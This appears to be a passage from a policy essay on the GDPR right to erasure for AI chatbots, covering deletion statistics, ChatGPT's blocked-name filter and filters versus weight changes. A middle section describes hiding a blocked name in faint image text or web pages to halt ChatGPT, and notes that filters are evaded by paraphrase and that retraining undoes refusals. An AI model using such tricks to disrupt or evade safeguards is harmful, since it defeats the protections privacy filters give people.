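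The French company Mistral has written its procedure mainly for customers. In Mistral AI's *How can I exercise my GDPR rights?*, erasure means deleting an account and the personal data the company stores, and people who want data corrected must write from the email address they registered with. There is a contact form, but no separate procedure for someone without an account who appears in an answer. GDPR rights don't depend on having an account, so Mistral would still have to deal with a request from that person.

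OpenAI's published figures don't show how often people in her position succeed, because they include no separate total for requests to remove a person from answers. According to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), the company received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024 and completed 98% of them at least in part, in under 72 hours on average. The figures cover its users, and the only reason it gives for refusing is that it couldn't verify an account, so most of these requests probably came from people deleting their own accounts or chats.

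Search engines refuse requests far more often. In the first half of 2026, people asked Bing to delist 46,510 web addresses and it accepted 45%, according to Microsoft's *"Right to be Forgotten" Requests*. It has accepted 51% since 2014. It accepted 56% in the United Kingdom and 22% in Germany, though people in the two countries may complain about different kinds of pages. A chatbot provider that seriously weighed privacy against public interest would probably not approve 98% of requests.

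Refusals also need reasons. The GDPR articles behind the Milan ruling on Google's standardised replies, which Telecompaper reported, bind chatbot providers too.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

ChatGPT once told a user that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation and gave it 28 days to correct the error. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when the company agreed to filter out the false statements. The filter blocked much more than those statements, and by the middle of the year the site's journalists had found that ChatGPT broke off whenever Hood's name came up.

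Hardly anybody else noticed until late November 2024, when Reddit users discovered that "David Mayer" had the same effect. ChatGPT replied that it was unable to produce a response and ended the chat. Asking it to read "reyam divad" from right to left didn't get around the block, according to 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*. People soon found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, also ended chats, as did David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI unblocked David Mayer and told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The company didn't answer Ars Technica's questions about the other names.

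Developers who used OpenAI's models through its API could use all these names normally. The block was therefore part of the ChatGPT product, and the models behind it could still write about Hood.

The filter affected everyone who shared a blocked name. In Ars Technica's example, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. The filter also let strangers interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer, hid the name in faint letters in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website could keep ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a blocked name to the text.

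The list also exposed people who had asked for privacy. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained online how to use the right to be forgotten to have ChatGPT's data about him deleted. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* infers that OpenAI responded by blocking his name. According to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*, the investor Justine Moore found at least six more blocked names, several of which belonged to people who had made right-to-be-forgotten requests. Xue, Magno and colleagues had needed the articles to find out whose pages Google had delisted, but anyone could check ChatGPT by typing in a name, as an employer does with an applicant's.

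But a blocked name was poor evidence that the person had asked for the block. Turley said that he had never sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him, and Zittrain had not asked for a block. Techdirt fairly criticised Ars Technica for claiming to know the reasons, because only Hood's case has a documented history. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted in Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*, speculated that OpenAI feared legal trouble over invented facts. Others guessed that the Mayer block concerned a Chechen ISIS member who had used the name. Years earlier, terrorist watch lists had confused the same man with a theatre historian called David Mayer.

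Search engines can avoid such speculation by showing the same notice about removed results whether or not they have removed anything. Microsoft links to its notice at the bottom of every Bing results page in the countries concerned, so readers can't tell from it whether results about a person were removed. A chatbot could also avoid speculation by answering questions about Marta K. the way it answers questions about an invented name.

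### Whether delisting is a precedent for suppression

The argument for suppression starts from the Costeja ruling, in which the CJEU let the notices stay in the newspaper's archive and required only that Google stop listing them under Costeja's name. A chatbot that doesn't mention the theft when somebody asks about Marta K. gives her much the same protection. On this view, it would be odd for the law to require more of a developer whose copy of the information is harder to read than a web page.

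Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy campaign group noyb, objects that AI companies can't just "hide" false information from users while they go on processing it internally. The GDPR does cover stored data, but if keeping hidden data were always unlawful, ordinary delisting by search engines would be too. A search engine can remove a page from the results for a person's name and keep it in its index, because other searches must still lead to it.

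The better reply is that the search engine has a reason to keep the page. People looking for thefts in Marta K.'s town in 2011 can still use it, and a newspaper is still responsible for it and can correct or delete it. If the newspaper deletes it, the page soon drops out of the index. The link between her name and the theft in a model's weights has hardly any use except to answer questions about her, and it doesn't change when the newspaper changes its page. Google never held the only copy of Costeja's notices, but a developer may end up with the last accessible trace of a report that every publisher has taken down, and no newspaper can correct or delete that trace for her.

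The campaigners' position is weaker than it looks when the accusation is invented. Nobody has an interest in keeping the false story that Arve Hjalmar Holmen killed his sons, but if ChatGPT assembled it from general patterns, the weights may contain no story to erase. Further training might make ChatGPT less likely to repeat it, and a filter might be the most reliable remedy.

Defenders of suppression also argue that the harm comes from answers. Google made this argument to regulators, and its *Generative AI and Privacy* (2024) recommends a "Focus on the Outputs". This is mostly right, since the numbers stored in a model don't harm anyone until the model is used. However, an association can affect an answer without appearing in it. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot to rank ten applicants, and the link with theft moves Marta K. from third place to eighth. The answer needn't contain the word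 "theft", so no filter would catch it. It is unknown whether old convictions affect models' answers this way, but an employer's software could produce thousands of such rankings without anybody reading the reasons.

Filters also fail. Paraphrased output from the models that Ippolito and colleagues tested got past one, and the accusations against Martin Bernklau reappeared after three days. Delisting is imperfect too, because people can search for other words, and the CJEU accepted that. But a delisted link stays out of the results for a name however often somebody searches for it, whereas a classifier that misses one answer in a hundred will eventually let the information through if somebody keeps asking. A provider that relies on a filter should therefore measure how often the information still gets through, and do so again whenever the chatbot changes.

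Grasshoff and colleagues conclude that filters don't technically erase anything, and see little role for them except as an emergency measure when every other remedy is disproportionate. That seems right where the weights can be shown to contain the conviction. The developer can immediately block answers that mention it, but should remove the reports before training the next model. Until then, it shouldn't tell Marta K. that it has erased her data.

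No regulator has decided whether blocking is enough. noyb's Austrian complaint against OpenAI raises the issue. It went to the Irish regulator and was still pending in late 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Jansen reports in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that Holmen's complaint was with the same regulator in October 2026.

### Marta K. and three chatbots

Suppose a chatbot mentions Marta K.'s theft because the information is stored in its model's weights, and the model runs only on the provider's computers. She can send the provider her evidence, proof that the conviction is spent, and an explanation of how the answers could harm her. She should ask the provider to block answers that link her name to the offence, rather than every answer that contains her name. She should also ask whether the block covers companies that use the model through the programming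 interface. If it doesn't, a recruitment firm's own chatbot may still mention the theft. A good block would protect her from most employers for as long as the provider maintains it, but she would have to make the same request to every other provider.

When people download a model and run it themselves, the developer can't filter its answers. The developer can train the model to decline questions about a person before releasing it, but people who download it can undo that with further training. If a company runs a public chatbot on the model, the person concerned can ask that company for a filter. She has no such remedy against a neighbour who runs it at home out of curiosity, because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities. Suppression therefore can't replace a change to the weights of a downloadable model, and even that change would protect her only from people who download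 the new version.

A chatbot that searches the web may find the 2011 report even if its weights contain nothing about her. OpenAI counted about 120.4 million average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU in the six months to September 2025, according to *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (Williams and Meijer, 2026). In April 2026 the European Commission was assessing whether to regulate it more strictly under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms and search engines. The outcome won't determine what the right to erasure requires, but the reasoning in *Costeja* fits such a chatbot well. The chatbot combines scattered pages about a named person into an overview, and a paragraph about her is more of an overview than a list of links.

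Delisting by Google or Bing may not keep the report out of the chatbot's answers, because it applies to searches that include Marta K.'s name, and a chatbot writes its own searches. If an employer asks whether she has ever been in trouble with the law, the chatbot might search for court reports from her town. The search engine could properly return the page, and the chatbot could then find her name in it. She should therefore give the chatbot's provider the addresses of all 43 reports and ask it to exclude them when answering questions about her. The 40 agency copies make this laborious, and a copy at a new address would need a new request.

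The model can still answer from its weights after the provider drops pages about the person from the chatbot's search results. Anonymising the pages doesn't prevent this either, since a model trained on the originals may fill in the missing name. The provider would have to test the chatbot with search both on and off, because the search results and the model can each supply details the other lacks.
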